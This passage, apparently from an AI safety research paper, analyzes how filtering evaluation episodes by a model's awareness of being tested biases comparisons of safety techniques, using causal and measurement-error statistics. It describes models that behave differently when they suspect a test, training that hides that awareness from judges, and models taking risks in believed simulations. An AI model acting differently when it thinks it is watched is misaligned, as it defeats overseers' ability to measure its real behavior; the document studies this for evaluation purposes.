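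The first term is positive when the scenarios that provoke more misbehavior are harder to recognize as evaluations, and negative when they are easier to recognize. Stratifying by scenario and weighting the scenarios by their original proportions removes this term but not the second, which comes from differences between episodes of the same scenario.

How much episodes of the same scenario can still differ depends on what the evaluator counts as one scenario. In Anthropic's automated investigations, the auditor starts from the same instructions for each model, but the conversation can then go many ways. Two investigations with the same instructions may differ a good deal in how suspicious they look and how tempting they are. Episodes have less room to differ when they all start from exactly the same prompt.

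There is some evidence that the exact prompt accounts for much of the variation in measured awareness. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri (2026) ran Kimi K2.5, an open model, on prompts that test for security and public-safety risks. At each sentence boundary in the model's reasoning, he calculated the probability that the next sentence would be "The user might be testing", and he used the highest value in each run as its score. Whether a run voiced awareness explained 0.4% of the variation in the score, while whether its prompt led to such a remark in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. Aranguri suggests treating awareness as a property of the prompt.

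If that is right, the remark appears largely at random across runs of the same prompt, and comparing the unaware runs of that prompt is close to fair. But these were mostly short exchanges. A model that works for hours with files and tools will encounter different things in each episode, and the prompt probably has less influence on whether the remark appears.

### Shared causes and colliders

Within a scenario, bias arises when something makes a model more likely to recognize the test and also changes how likely it is to misbehave. Longer reasoning could plausibly do this, because it gives a model more time to notice that a situation looks staged and to think about who might be harmed. Ethical reasoning could do the same, since a model that asks why someone has put it in a moral dilemma may conclude that the dilemma is a test.

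The technique also affects awareness, so arrows from both the technique and reasoning point to awareness in the causal diagram. This makes awareness a collider, a variable with two causes. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose both models reason at length in half of their episodes of a single scenario. If neither model recognized the test, each would misbehave in 10% of its long-reasoning episodes and 30% of its short ones, or 20% overall. Model B recognizes the test in 10% of short episodes and 50% of long ones. Technique A raises both rates by 40 points, so model A recognizes the test in 50% of short episodes and 90% of long ones. Out of 1,000 episodes each, model A has 250 short and 50 long unaware episodes, with a misbehavior rate of 26.7%, while model B has 450 short and 250 long, with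 a rate of 22.9%. Model A looks worse by almost 4 points, although the techniques don't affect behavior when the models don't recognize the test. An unaware episode from model A probably involved little reasoning, because model A recognizes almost every test it reasons about at length.

The evaluator could correct the bias in this example by recording how long the model reasoned. But if a technique works partly by making the model reason longer, comparing episodes of equal length would hide that part of its benefit. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by averaging over each model's own mix of long and short episodes. Shared causes that leave no trace in the transcript are harder to correct for.

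Feng and colleagues may have found such a cause in QwQ-32B, another open model. They located neurons, single units of the network, whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level nearly eliminated verbalized awareness. It also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, as one would expect if awareness causes refusals. But refusals also fell on questions where the model mentioned no test either with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing as many randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

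To find out why, the team repeated the intervention but preserved these neurons' direct contribution to refusal. About half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing remained rare. The loss of these mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the original drop in refusals, with a margin of error that includes zero. Unspoken awareness of being tested or other internal changes could explain the rest.

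In this model, the same neurons promote remarks about testing and, separately, refusal. If these neurons are more active in some episodes than in others, a filter on those remarks will tend to discard episodes in which the model would have refused anyway. The rate of harmful compliance in the remaining episodes would then be too high, and the error would be larger for a technique that strengthens these neurons. Feng and colleagues found more neurons of this kind in OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning, but they tested the link with refusal only in QwQ-32B. Refusing a request is also a simpler behavior than most of those that safety tests measure in agents.

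A system prompt can also be a shared cause. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models. An evaluator who compares prompts with and without such instructions should expect the filter to remove very different shares of their episodes.

### When behavior prompts the remark

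A model may also decline a request first and only afterward mention that the request looks like a test. In that case the good behavior led to the remark, so dropping the episodes that contain the remark removes good behavior from the count.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of episodes, and awareness doesn't affect how either behaves. After behaving well, model A mentions testing half the time and model B a tenth of the time. Neither mentions it after misbehaving. If we filter out the episodes that mention testing, 100 episodes from A leave 20 bad and 40 good, a misbehavior rate of 33%. The same number from B leave 20 bad and 72 good, a rate of 22%. A looks more dangerous only because it mentions testing more often after behaving well. If a model instead excused its misconduct by calling the situation a simulation, the filter would remove bad episodes and make the model look safer.

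Transcripts often don't show whether a model's awareness of being tested came before its safe behavior. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs by AI agents for language about being tested. Most matches were ordinary task terms, such as "supervisor" process. The clear cases came mostly from Gemini Pro in runs where something blocked the agent's path, and they usually accompanied a refusal or a safe way of finishing the task. Awareness may have caused the safe behavior, or the model may have already been stopping and mentioned testing to explain why.

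A partial remedy is to also ask the judge whether a model's suspicion of a test influenced its decision. *Training Natural Schemers* used a judge to score suspicion and influence separately. Across 3,555 episodes from three tasks, the judge found suspicion in 13 and an influence on the decision in only 4 of those. Filtering on influence would therefore have removed fewer episodes than filtering on suspicion, though either filter would have been harmless at these rates. The judge can only assess influence from the reasons a model writes down, which may not be the reasons it acted on.

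### Awareness that arises during an episode

So far each episode has been either aware or unaware throughout, but in a long task a model can become suspicious partway through. *Trilemma (2026)* studied AI agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. Some agents noticed that the clock advanced with each use of a tool, and others blamed an odd message or timestamp on the simulation. After checking, the study classed 26% of 350 agents as suspecting that the situation, people or data were constructed. A further 11% treated only the environment as simulated. An agent can find clues like these only by working in the environment for a while, so agents that work longer find more of them.

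Dropping episodes that show awareness can bias the comparison if misbehavior shortens an episode. Suppose models A and B use different safety techniques. At each step, each model has a 5% chance of noticing a clue that it is being evaluated, and noticing has no effect on its behavior. In 20% of episodes, each model takes a forbidden shortcut at step 5, which ends the episode. Otherwise it finishes the task honestly, which takes A 20 steps and B 10. If the evaluator drops every episode with any sign of awareness, the misbehavior rate is 35% for A and 24% for B, because honest episodes last longer and so are more likely to be dropped, especially A's. If the evaluator drops only episodes in which awareness arose in the first five steps, both rates are 20%.

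An evaluator therefore needs to know when awareness began as well as whether it occurred. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* formally defines this moment as the first step of text generation at which awareness is triggered. The paper's model was built to print a meaningless marker whenever it believes it is being tested. The marker appears only in the response that follows the reasoning, so an evaluator can tell from it that awareness occurred but not when it began.

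Measuring awareness before the model has done anything avoids both this problem and reverse causation. Even when calculated before the first word of reasoning, Aranguri's score ranked a random test prompt above a random real one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an early measurement misses any awareness that develops later and changes what the model does next, as may have happened when Opus 4.6 grew suspicious after getting stuck. For most tests, a better cutoff for the measurement is the model's first opportunity to misbehave. Episodes with several such opportunities are harder to handle, because what the model does at the first can affect whether it is suspicious by the second.

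### Principal strata

Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) considers a trial of a drug in which some patients die before doctors can measure their quality of life. Comparing the survivors in each group may be unfair, because a drug that keeps frail patients alive can lower the average quality of life among survivors. An aware episode is like a patient who died, because it has no unaware behavior to measure.

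Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, analyzed the general problem of adjusting for a variable that the treatment has affected. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) cite him for the condition that such a variable must be as good as random for the comparison to be causal, the same condition that applies to the unaware-only contrast. For observational studies, where the researcher doesn't assign the treatment, Rosenbaum wrote that adjusting for the variable and leaving it out can each produce bias, and that no single course suits every study. But in a safety comparison on shared scenarios, leaving awareness out gives a fair estimate of the technique's whole effect in the test, including any improvement that comes from the model recognizing more tests.

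The never-aware episodes form what *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) calls a principal stratum, a group of cases that would all have the same pair of values under the two treatments for a variable measured after treatment, here awareness. The treatment a case receives doesn't change its stratum, so comparing the treatments within a stratum gives a causal effect.

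There are four strata for evaluation awareness. Suppose the evaluator could run each of the 1,000 episodes in the blatant and subtle example with either technique. Suppose also that, within each kind of scenario, whether the model recognizes an episode as an evaluation under A is unrelated to whether it does under B.

| Stratum | Episodes | Misbehavior if unaware | Counted in the unaware-only rate of |
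|---|---|---|---|
| Never aware | 400 | 14% | A and B |
| Aware only under A | 400 | 26% | B |
| Aware only under B | 100 | 14% | A |
| Always aware | 100 | 26% | neither |

A's unaware-only rate covers the never-aware episodes and those that only B would recognize, with misbehavior in 70 of 500, or 14%. B's rate covers the never-aware episodes and those that only A would recognize, with misbehavior in 160 of 800, or 20%. A's false advantage comes from the 400 episodes that only A recognizes, because they are mostly blatant and are included only in B's rate.

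The test shows unaware behavior under both techniques only in the never-aware episodes. Both models misbehave in 14% of these, so comparing the models on this group correctly finds no difference. In the second and third groups, unaware behavior is missing for one model, and in the last group it is missing for both. An evaluator could observe the missing behavior only by changing whether the models believe they are being tested.

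The results don't show which unaware episodes are never-aware. The same data would arise if the model recognized every test under A that it recognizes under B, as well as others. Then 500 episodes would be never-aware, 300 would be recognized only under A, none only under B, and 200 under both. Medical researchers often make a similar assumption, called monotonicity. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that a remote-care program for older people never causes a death that ordinary care would have prevented, so anyone who survives under ordinary care would also survive under the program. Likewise, if technique A never makes a model miss a test that it would recognize under B, all of A's unaware episodes are never-aware, although B's remain a mixture. That is a strong assumption for models whose output varies randomly between runs. Without it,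 an evaluator can still calculate bounds on the never-aware contrast.

Doctors can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, but evaluators can run the same scenario many times with each technique. They can then keep only the scenarios in which neither model ever shows awareness of being evaluated. This may leave few scenarios, but it comes closer to a never-aware comparison than OpenAI's restriction to tasks on which neither Astra nor Sol showed awareness in the run it examined.

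The never-aware contrast also measures something narrower than a developer usually wants to know. Suppose technique A lowered unaware misbehavior from 30% to 15% on blatant tests and didn't change it on subtle ones. If neither model recognized any test, A would lower the misbehavior rate from 20% to 12.5%. Among the 400 never-aware episodes, 320 of which are from subtle tests, it would lower the rate only from 14% to 11%. Both reductions are real effects of the technique, but the second is averaged mostly over subtle tests.

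Critics of principal strata have made this point in general. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the method describes an unknown part of the population, which may be small or even empty, so its use for decisions is unclear. It also objects that estimating the effect requires assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether the strata are a worthwhile goal or only a tool for reaching other estimates. In safety testing, there is some reason to care about the never-aware group itself, because tests that neither model recognizes are probably among the most realistic. But a technique that prevents serious misconduct in an obvious trap may also prevent it in real situations.

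### Unaware-only rates as descriptions

An unaware-only rate is a valid description of the test, as long as the evaluator makes no causal claim from it. The statistics textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* distinguishes predictive comparisons, which describe how outcomes differ between groups of cases, from causal comparisons, which describe what would happen as a result of a treatment. Model A misbehaved in 14% of the episodes it failed to recognize as tests, and Model B in 20%. If the evaluator ran the same test again, these figures would predict the new unaware-only rates well.

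They would not predict what happens when a developer replaces technique B with technique A. Someone who chooses A for its lower rate is treating the 6-point difference as an effect of the technique, even if the report doesn't describe it that way. Pan and Pan recommend that evaluators state which population a filtered score describes, and this applies here too. In this example, evaluators would report that 80% of A's unaware episodes came from subtle tests, compared with 50% of B's, and give the rates for each kind of test.

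## How errors in the awareness measure bias the corrected rates

Selection distorts an unaware-only rate even when the evaluator knows exactly which episodes were aware. In practice, the evaluator relies on a judge or a probe, which misses some aware episodes, especially those in which the model writes nothing about a test, and flags some unaware ones. To isolate the effect of these errors, we assume in this section that awareness arises at random, so that the misbehavior rate in truly unaware episodes is the rate the evaluator wants.

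### The unaware-only rate as a mixture

Two numbers describe how well a measure works. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly aware episodes that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly unaware episodes that it leaves unflagged. As before, s is the true share of aware episodes, r₁ the misbehavior rate in them and r₀ the rate in unaware ones. The unflagged episodes then consist of (1 − s) × Sp truly unaware episodes and s × (1 − Se) aware ones that the measure missed. The evaluator can't tell the two apart and calculates

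measured rate = [(1 − s) × Sp × r₀ + s × (1 − Se) × r₁] / [(1 − s) × Sp + s × (1 − Se)].

If c is the share of unflagged episodes that are really aware, this simplifies to

measured rate = r₀ − c × (r₀ − r₁).

The error therefore depends on how many aware episodes slip through and on how differently the model behaves in them.

In 1,000 episodes with the figures used earlier for model A, the model is aware in 600 and misbehaves in 12 of those (2%), and it is unaware in 400 and misbehaves in 80 of those (20%). Suppose the measure never flags an unaware episode. If it flags half of the aware ones, the other 300, with 6 cases of misbehavior, are counted as unaware, and the measured rate is 86 out of 700, or 12.3%. If it flags 90% of the aware ones, the measured rate is 17.7%. Even the better measure understates the true rate of 20% by more than 2 points, because the 60 aware episodes it misses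 make up 13% of the episodes counted as unaware.

Even a measure that is equally accurate for two models can lead to the wrong ranking. In the same example, Model B was aware in only 200 episodes and misbehaved in 15% of the other 800. With a sensitivity of 50% for both models, B's measured rate is 13.6% and A's is 12.3%, so A looks safer although its true rate is 5 points higher. Missed episodes lower A's rate more because A has three times as many aware episodes for the measure to miss.

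### Training that makes awareness silent

Now suppose that techniques A and B both produce models that are aware in 60% of episodes and misbehave in 2% of aware episodes and 20% of unaware ones. The only difference is that A discourages the model from mentioning tests, so a judge reading the reasoning catches 50% of aware episodes under A and 90% under B. Among episodes the judge does not flag as aware, the misbehavior rate is 12.3% for A and 17.7% for B, which makes A appear 5.4 points safer.

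This advantage comes from episodes in which the model behaves well because it has recognized a test. Under B, the judge removes most of these episodes, as the evaluator intended. Under A, half of them stay in the unaware group and lower its misbehavior rate. A developer who chose among techniques by their unaware-only rates would tend to unintentionally favor those that suppress verbalization.

Training changes how much models say about being tested. Preference training lowered verbalized awareness in OLMo-3, though nobody knows how far recognition itself fell. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows how large the gap between recognition and verbalization can become when researchers create it on purpose. The team trained the marker-printing model described earlier, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, on reasoning from which another model had removed all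 mentions of tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic multiple-choice questions, the trained model printed the marker in 99.7% of responses, but a judge found that the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17.0%. If the marker is right, the judge detected about one aware episode in six.

Released models may differ by as much. The same paper reports that when AISI asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, detection rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, even though spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, as noted earlier. As a rough calculation, if each model had been aware in the share of cases it could identify when asked, a reader who missed no spontaneous mention would have caught 88% of the aware cases for Opus 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.6. The question probably prompted some of the recognition, so the real drop in the share caught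 may be smaller. Anthropic's system card, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, counts the fall in verbalized awareness as an improvement but says silent awareness confounds the result.

The bias changes sign if awareness makes behavior worse. A model may take risks in what it believes is a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's cybersecurity challenges. If the two models in the example misbehaved in 30% of aware episodes instead of 2%, missed episodes would raise the measured rates to 24.3% under A and 21.3% under B. A, the technique that silences awareness, would then look 3 points more dangerous. An evaluator who doesn't know whether awareness improves or worsens a model's behavior can't tell which technique the errors favor. The direction seems to vary. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*,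 Abdelnabi and Salem found that artificially raising or lowering test awareness moved safety-relevant behavior in different directions in different models.

### False positives and thresholds

Wrongly flagging unaware episodes biases the unaware-only rate less than missing aware ones does. If the measure catches every aware episode, false flags that fall at random shrink the sample without biasing the rate. If it misses some aware episodes, false flags slightly increase the bias, because the missed episodes become a larger share of those that remain. With a sensitivity of 90%, reducing specificity from 100% to 80% lowers the measured rate in the example from 17.7% to 17.2%.

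False positives mainly distort the misbehavior rate among flagged episodes, which matters to anyone who stratifies by measured awareness. Suppose a model recognizes only 20 of 1,000 tests, and misbehaves in 2% of the episodes in which it is aware and 20% of the rest. A measure with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99% flags 10 aware episodes and about 10 unaware ones. Because about half of the flagged episodes are unaware, the misbehavior rate among them is about 11% instead of 2%. A reader might wrongly conclude that awareness does little to reduce this model's misbehavior.

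Many judges give a graded score, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff for counting an episode as aware. The four-point scale that Heidari and colleagues used allows three cutoffs. The table uses invented error rates and the same 1,000 episodes as before, with a true unaware rate of 20%.

| Lowest score counted as aware | Sensitivity | Specificity | Episodes flagged | Unaware-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
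| 1 (weak awareness) | 90% | 80% | 620 | 17.2% |
| 2 (explicit awareness) | 50% | 100% | 300 | 12.3% |
| 3 (adapts its strategy) | 10% | 100% | 60 | 9.7% |

The strictest definition of awareness barely changes the rate from its raw value of 9.2%. Evaluators who have graded awareness scores should report the rate at every cutoff. A low cutoff is usually safer for an unaware-only rate, because false flags mostly just reduce the sample size if they don't depend on how the model behaved.

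### Errors that depend on behavior

How an episode ended can influence the awareness verdict of a judge that reads the whole transcript. The judge might treat unusual caution as a sign that the model suspected a test. Suppose it flags every aware episode in the example but also a quarter of the unaware episodes in which the model behaved well. That leaves 80 cases of misbehavior among 320 episodes, and the measured rate rises from 20% to 25%. If the judge instead flags a quarter of the unaware episodes in which the model misbehaved, perhaps because it treats reckless conduct as a sign that the model thought it was in a sandbox, the rate falls to 15.8%.

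Epidemiologists call this kind of error "differential" because the measurement of one variable depends on the true value of the other. It is more troublesome than random error because it biases the rate even when awareness has no effect on behavior.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2012), in *Results on Differential and Dependent Measurement Error*, distinguish this from dependent error, in which the errors in the two measurements are related. Evaluators risk dependent error when one judge scores both awareness and misbehavior. Suppose the judge fails to follow a random tenth of transcripts and marks them unaware and safe by default, but scores the rest perfectly. The unflagged group then contains 360 correctly scored episodes, 72 of them with misbehavior, and 100 episodes marked safe by default, for a measured misbehavior rate of 15.7%. Random error in an exposure usually makes an effect look smaller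 than it is, but *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists an exception for exposures and outcomes that people report on the same questionnaire. The same exception applies when one judge scores a transcript for both awareness and misbehavior.

Using separate judges for awareness and behavior makes dependent error less likely. It also helps to show the awareness judge only the transcript up to the model's first opportunity to misbehave, the cutoff suggested earlier, so that the outcome can't influence its score.

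### Bias that remains after adjustment

Standardizing on a poor awareness measure is often better than not standardizing at all, but it can leave most of the bias in place. In the original comparison, the raw rates put model A 3.2 points ahead of B, while standardizing on true awareness puts it 3.0 points behind. Standardizing on a measure that detects half of the aware episodes leaves A 1.0 point ahead, which removes about a third of the bias but still favors the wrong model. With a sensitivity of 90%, A is correctly placed behind B, but by 1.9 points, about 60% of the true difference.

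Medical researchers call this problem residual confounding. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes a warning that misclassifying even 10% of cases can prevent adequate control of confounding. It also describes the typical mistake, in which researchers measure the true cause badly and a correlated factor precisely, and so may conclude that the correlated factor is the cause. An evaluator always knows which technique a model received but measures awareness with error, so the comparison tends to attribute effects of awareness to the technique.

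From 1980 onward, epidemiologists relied on Greenland's claim that adjusting for a misclassified yes-or-no variable gives an answer between the unadjusted and the true one. *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011) proves the claim for cases where the error rates are the same in both groups and for both outcomes, and where the variable affects the outcome in the same direction in both groups. That proof covers confounders, which come before the treatment, whereas awareness comes after it. *Analytic Results on the Bias Due to Nondifferential Misclassification* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2012) connects the two cases through a correspondence between the formulas for direct effects and those for confounded treatments.

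Both conditions can fail in a safety comparison. The errors differ between groups whenever a technique stops a model from voicing its awareness, and awareness has opposite effects on the two models if one technique makes a model careful in tests while the other makes it careless. In a counterexample that Ogburn and VanderWeele constructed, the true risk ratio is 1.246, the unadjusted ratio is 1.244 and the adjusted ratio is 1.203, so adjusting moves the estimate further from the truth. At first, making the measure less sensitive brings the adjusted ratio closer to the true one. Evaluators can partly check the second condition. If flagged episodes have less misbehavior than unflagged ones for one model and more for the other, and the errors don't depend on technique or behavior, then awareness affects the two models in opposite directions. Finding the same direction in both models doesn't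 prove that the condition holds.

Keeping all four grades of an awareness score as separate strata doesn't guarantee that adjustment will reduce bias. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite Brenner's finding that adjusting for a misclassified variable with more than two levels can leave more bias than not adjusting, or reverse the direction of the bias.

### Correcting the counts with a validation sample

An evaluator who knows the awareness measure's error rates can correct for the errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that researchers who use automated classifiers should do this routinely, because reporting a classifier's accuracy doesn't correct the results that depend on it. Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that even labels with more than 90% accuracy can produce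 substantial bias, because the mistakes are rarely random.

The standard procedure starts with a validation sample, a random subset of episodes for which someone uses a better method to determine whether the model was aware of being evaluated. The evaluator compares the measure with these labels and estimates its sensitivity and specificity separately for episodes with and without misbehavior under each technique, which makes four groups when comparing two techniques. Misbehavior is usually rare, so a random sample of all episodes would contain few cases of it, and the evaluator should sample each group separately.

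Within any one group, the errors turn true counts into measured counts as follows:

flagged = Se × aware + (1 − Sp) × unaware

unflagged = (1 − Se) × aware + Sp × unaware.

The four coefficients form a two-by-two matrix, and inverting it recovers the true counts. For the unaware episodes the solution is

unaware = (Se × all episodes in the group − flagged) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Applied to technique A, with a sensitivity of 50% and perfect specificity, it gives these results.

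| Outcome | Flagged | Unflagged | Corrected number of unaware episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved | 6 | 86 | (0.5 × 92 − 6) / 0.5 = 80 |
| Behaved well | 294 | 614 | (0.5 × 908 − 294) / 0.5 = 320 |

The corrected rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. The same calculation with technique B's sensitivity of 90% also gives 20%, so the false gap of 5.4 points disappears. Using separate error rates for the two outcomes also corrects for the judge that mistakes caution for awareness. That judge's specificity is 75% for good behavior and 100% for misbehavior, and using each figure for its own outcome again gives 20%.

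Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, trace this matrix method to Barron in 1977 and compare it with Marshall's more direct method from 1990. Marshall's method uses predictive values, the shares of flagged and unflagged cases that the measure got right. For technique A, an evaluator would label a sample of unflagged episodes and find that about 93% of those with misbehavior, but only 52% of those without, were truly unaware. Multiplying these shares by the 86 and 614 unflagged episodes again gives about 80 and 320 truly unaware ones. Nouri and colleagues found the direct method more precise in all of their simulations. But predictive values depend on how common awareness is, so values from one test can't be reused for another that models recognize more or less often.

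Nouri and colleagues also show how much the corrected estimate depends on the assumptions. In a study of sudden infant death and antibiotics in pregnancy, mothers reported their antibiotic use in interviews, and medical records were used as the true values for a validation sample. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.12. The matrix method raised it to 1.26 on the assumption that mothers of healthy infants and mothers of infants who died misreported equally often, and to about 1.31 without that assumption. *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions* (Johnson, Flanders and colleagues, 2014) makes the general point that corrections for misclassification depend on such assumptions.

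### Where the correction breaks down

The divisor Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that flags aware and unaware episodes equally often. The correction is undefined when J is 0, because the flags then contain no information about awareness. The correction magnifies every chance fluctuation when J is close to 0.

Suppose technique A's judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, so J is 0.1. On average, it flags 38 of the 92 episodes with misbehavior, and the formula correctly returns 80 unaware episodes. But if it flags 43, the formula returns 30, and the corrected misbehavior rate drops from 20% to 8.6%. If it flags 33, the formula returns 130 unaware episodes out of 92, which is impossible. Deviations of this size are common because the standard deviation of the number flagged is almost 5. With the earlier judge, whose J is 0.5, five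 extra flags would lower the rate only to 17.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to model judges that grade answers as right or wrong. Its variance formula divides by J², so halving J roughly quadruples the variance. Running more test episodes reduces the variance only up to a point, because reducing the uncertainty about the error rates requires labeling more validation cases.

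Because labeling is expensive, an evaluator may want to estimate the error rates once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the validation and test data differ, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested cases where that condition fails. In one, judges graded biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower, and correcting them with error rates estimated on Qwen alone put it 33.0 points lower. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy then ran from −64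 to +53 points.

For awareness, the condition fails if one technique makes the model less likely than the other to say so when it recognizes a test. If the evaluator in the two-technique example used the average sensitivity of 70% for both techniques, the corrected rates would be 14.6% for A and 33.5% for B. The false gap would be 18.9 points, compared with 5.4 with no correction. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and making a weaker claim if J is low or the difference is large.

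A more robust alternative is to rely mainly on the labeled cases and use the judge's verdicts on the rest only to make the estimate more precise. In Fiedler's tests, one such method, PPI++, got the direction right for the biology answers, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high. According to Egami and Shin, these methods need no assumptions about how the automated labels err. Available software includes an R package that *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends for correcting both outcomes and predictors, such as awareness here.

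### No ground truth for silent awareness

All of these corrections need true labels for at least some episodes. People can read a transcript and decide whether the model mentioned a test, but those labels only test how well the judge detects verbalized awareness. Suppose technique A's model doesn't mention the test in half of the episodes where it is aware of it, and the judge catches every mention in the other half. Human readers would always agree with the judge, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%, and the evaluator would leave the rate at 12.3%, almost 8 points too low.

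There is no record against which to check measurements of silent awareness, as medical records could be used to check mothers' memories. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains that asking the model changes its input. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't reveal whether the model noticed. The paper's marker provides a label for each episode, but only in a model trained to print it. We leave for later the empirical question of how well existing judges and probes do against such partial standards.

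Egami and Shin's method needs no true labels. It combines three or more imperfect measures whose errors are independent given the true label and the observed features of each case. Three yes-or-no measures have eight possible combinations of answers, and the frequencies of those combinations are just enough to determine seven unknowns: the share of aware episodes and each measure's sensitivity and specificity. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a similar method with repeated verdicts from a language model, but its results depend more on the statistical model being correct.

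For evaluation awareness, the three measures might be a judge, a probe and a direct question. Three judges that read the same reasoning would not work, because they would all miss silent awareness, and their agreement would lead the calculation to count those episodes as unaware. A probe trained on reasoning that mentions tests may miss silent awareness too. Egami and Shin allow for shared causes of error that the evaluator can observe, such as the difficulty of a text, and with more than three measures they can test whether the assumption fits the data. But an evaluator cannot directly observe a model's tendency to leave awareness out of its reasoning. The evaluator therefore has to assume a sensitivity for silent awareness, and can at most calculate the result for a range of plausible values.

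## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and sample size

An evaluator who can neither remove selection nor measure silent awareness can still calculate bounds, which are the ends of the range of answers consistent with the data. If the range is too wide to rank two techniques, the evaluator can ask what would have to be true for the ranking to change.

### Bounds on the never-aware episodes

In the original example, each model ran 1,000 episodes. Model A had 400 unaware episodes and misbehaved in 80 of them, while model B had 800 and misbehaved in 120 of them. Suppose again that the awareness flags are correct. The evaluator wants to compare the techniques on never-aware episodes but doesn't know which ones those are.

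*Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) derives bounds for experiments in which some outcomes don't exist, such as the later test scores of students who drop out. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) develops a simple trimming method for a similar problem. Lee studied whether Job Corps, an American training program, raised wages, which he could observe only for people who had a job.

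Lee's bounds assume monotonicity, which implies that all 400 of A's unaware episodes are never-aware. These make up half of the 800 episodes that are unaware under B. A's misbehavior rate in the never-aware episodes is 20%. B's rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of its 120 unaware episodes with misbehavior are never-aware, to 30% (120 out of 400), if all of them are. The difference A minus B therefore lies between −10 and +20 points, so the evaluator can't tell which technique is safer.

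The share of episodes to trim from B is

(B's unaware share − A's unaware share) / B's unaware share = (80% − 40%) / 80% = 50%.

In Lee's study, 61% of the program group and 57% of the control group had observed wages four years later, so he had to trim only 6.8% of the program group's observed wages. His bounds on the wage effect ran from −1.9% to +9.3%. Bounds are useful when two techniques' models recognize tests at similar rates, but they widen quickly as the difference in rates grows.

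Without monotonicity, the evaluator knows only that A recognized 600 episodes and B recognized 200. Together these cover at most 800 episodes, so at least 200 are never-aware. If there are exactly 200, they could include anywhere from none to all of A's 80 cases of misbehavior, so A's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. By the same reasoning, B's 120 cases give a range of 0% to 60%. A's rate minus B's then lies between −60 and +40 percentage points. In *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, Imai (2008) proved that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

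Even this range exists only because the two unaware shares add up to more than 100%. If each model had recognized half of the tests, there might be no never-aware episodes, and the data would not restrict the difference.

Monotonicity therefore matters a great deal, but the evaluator can only partly check it. Imai points out a testable implication, which here is that A can't have more unaware episodes than B. This must hold in every scenario, so one scenario that B recognizes clearly more often than A does is enough to refute monotonicity. Passing the check doesn't prove monotonicity, because A could still miss some tests that B would recognize. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces monotonicity with a stochastic version, which seems better suited to language models because their output varies between runs.

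Zhang and Rubin also considered an assumption about which cases have better outcomes. Suppose the never-aware episodes come mostly from subtle tests, and subtle tests provoke at least as much misbehavior under B as the tests that only A recognizes. B's misbehavior rate in the never-aware episodes is then at least its overall unaware rate of 15%, and the bounds become −10 to +5 points. If subtle tests instead provoke no more misbehavior than the others, the bounds become +5 to +20 points, so B is safer. The evaluator can get some evidence on which assumption holds by comparing B's unaware behavior between scenarios that A often recognizes and scenarios that A rarely recognizes.

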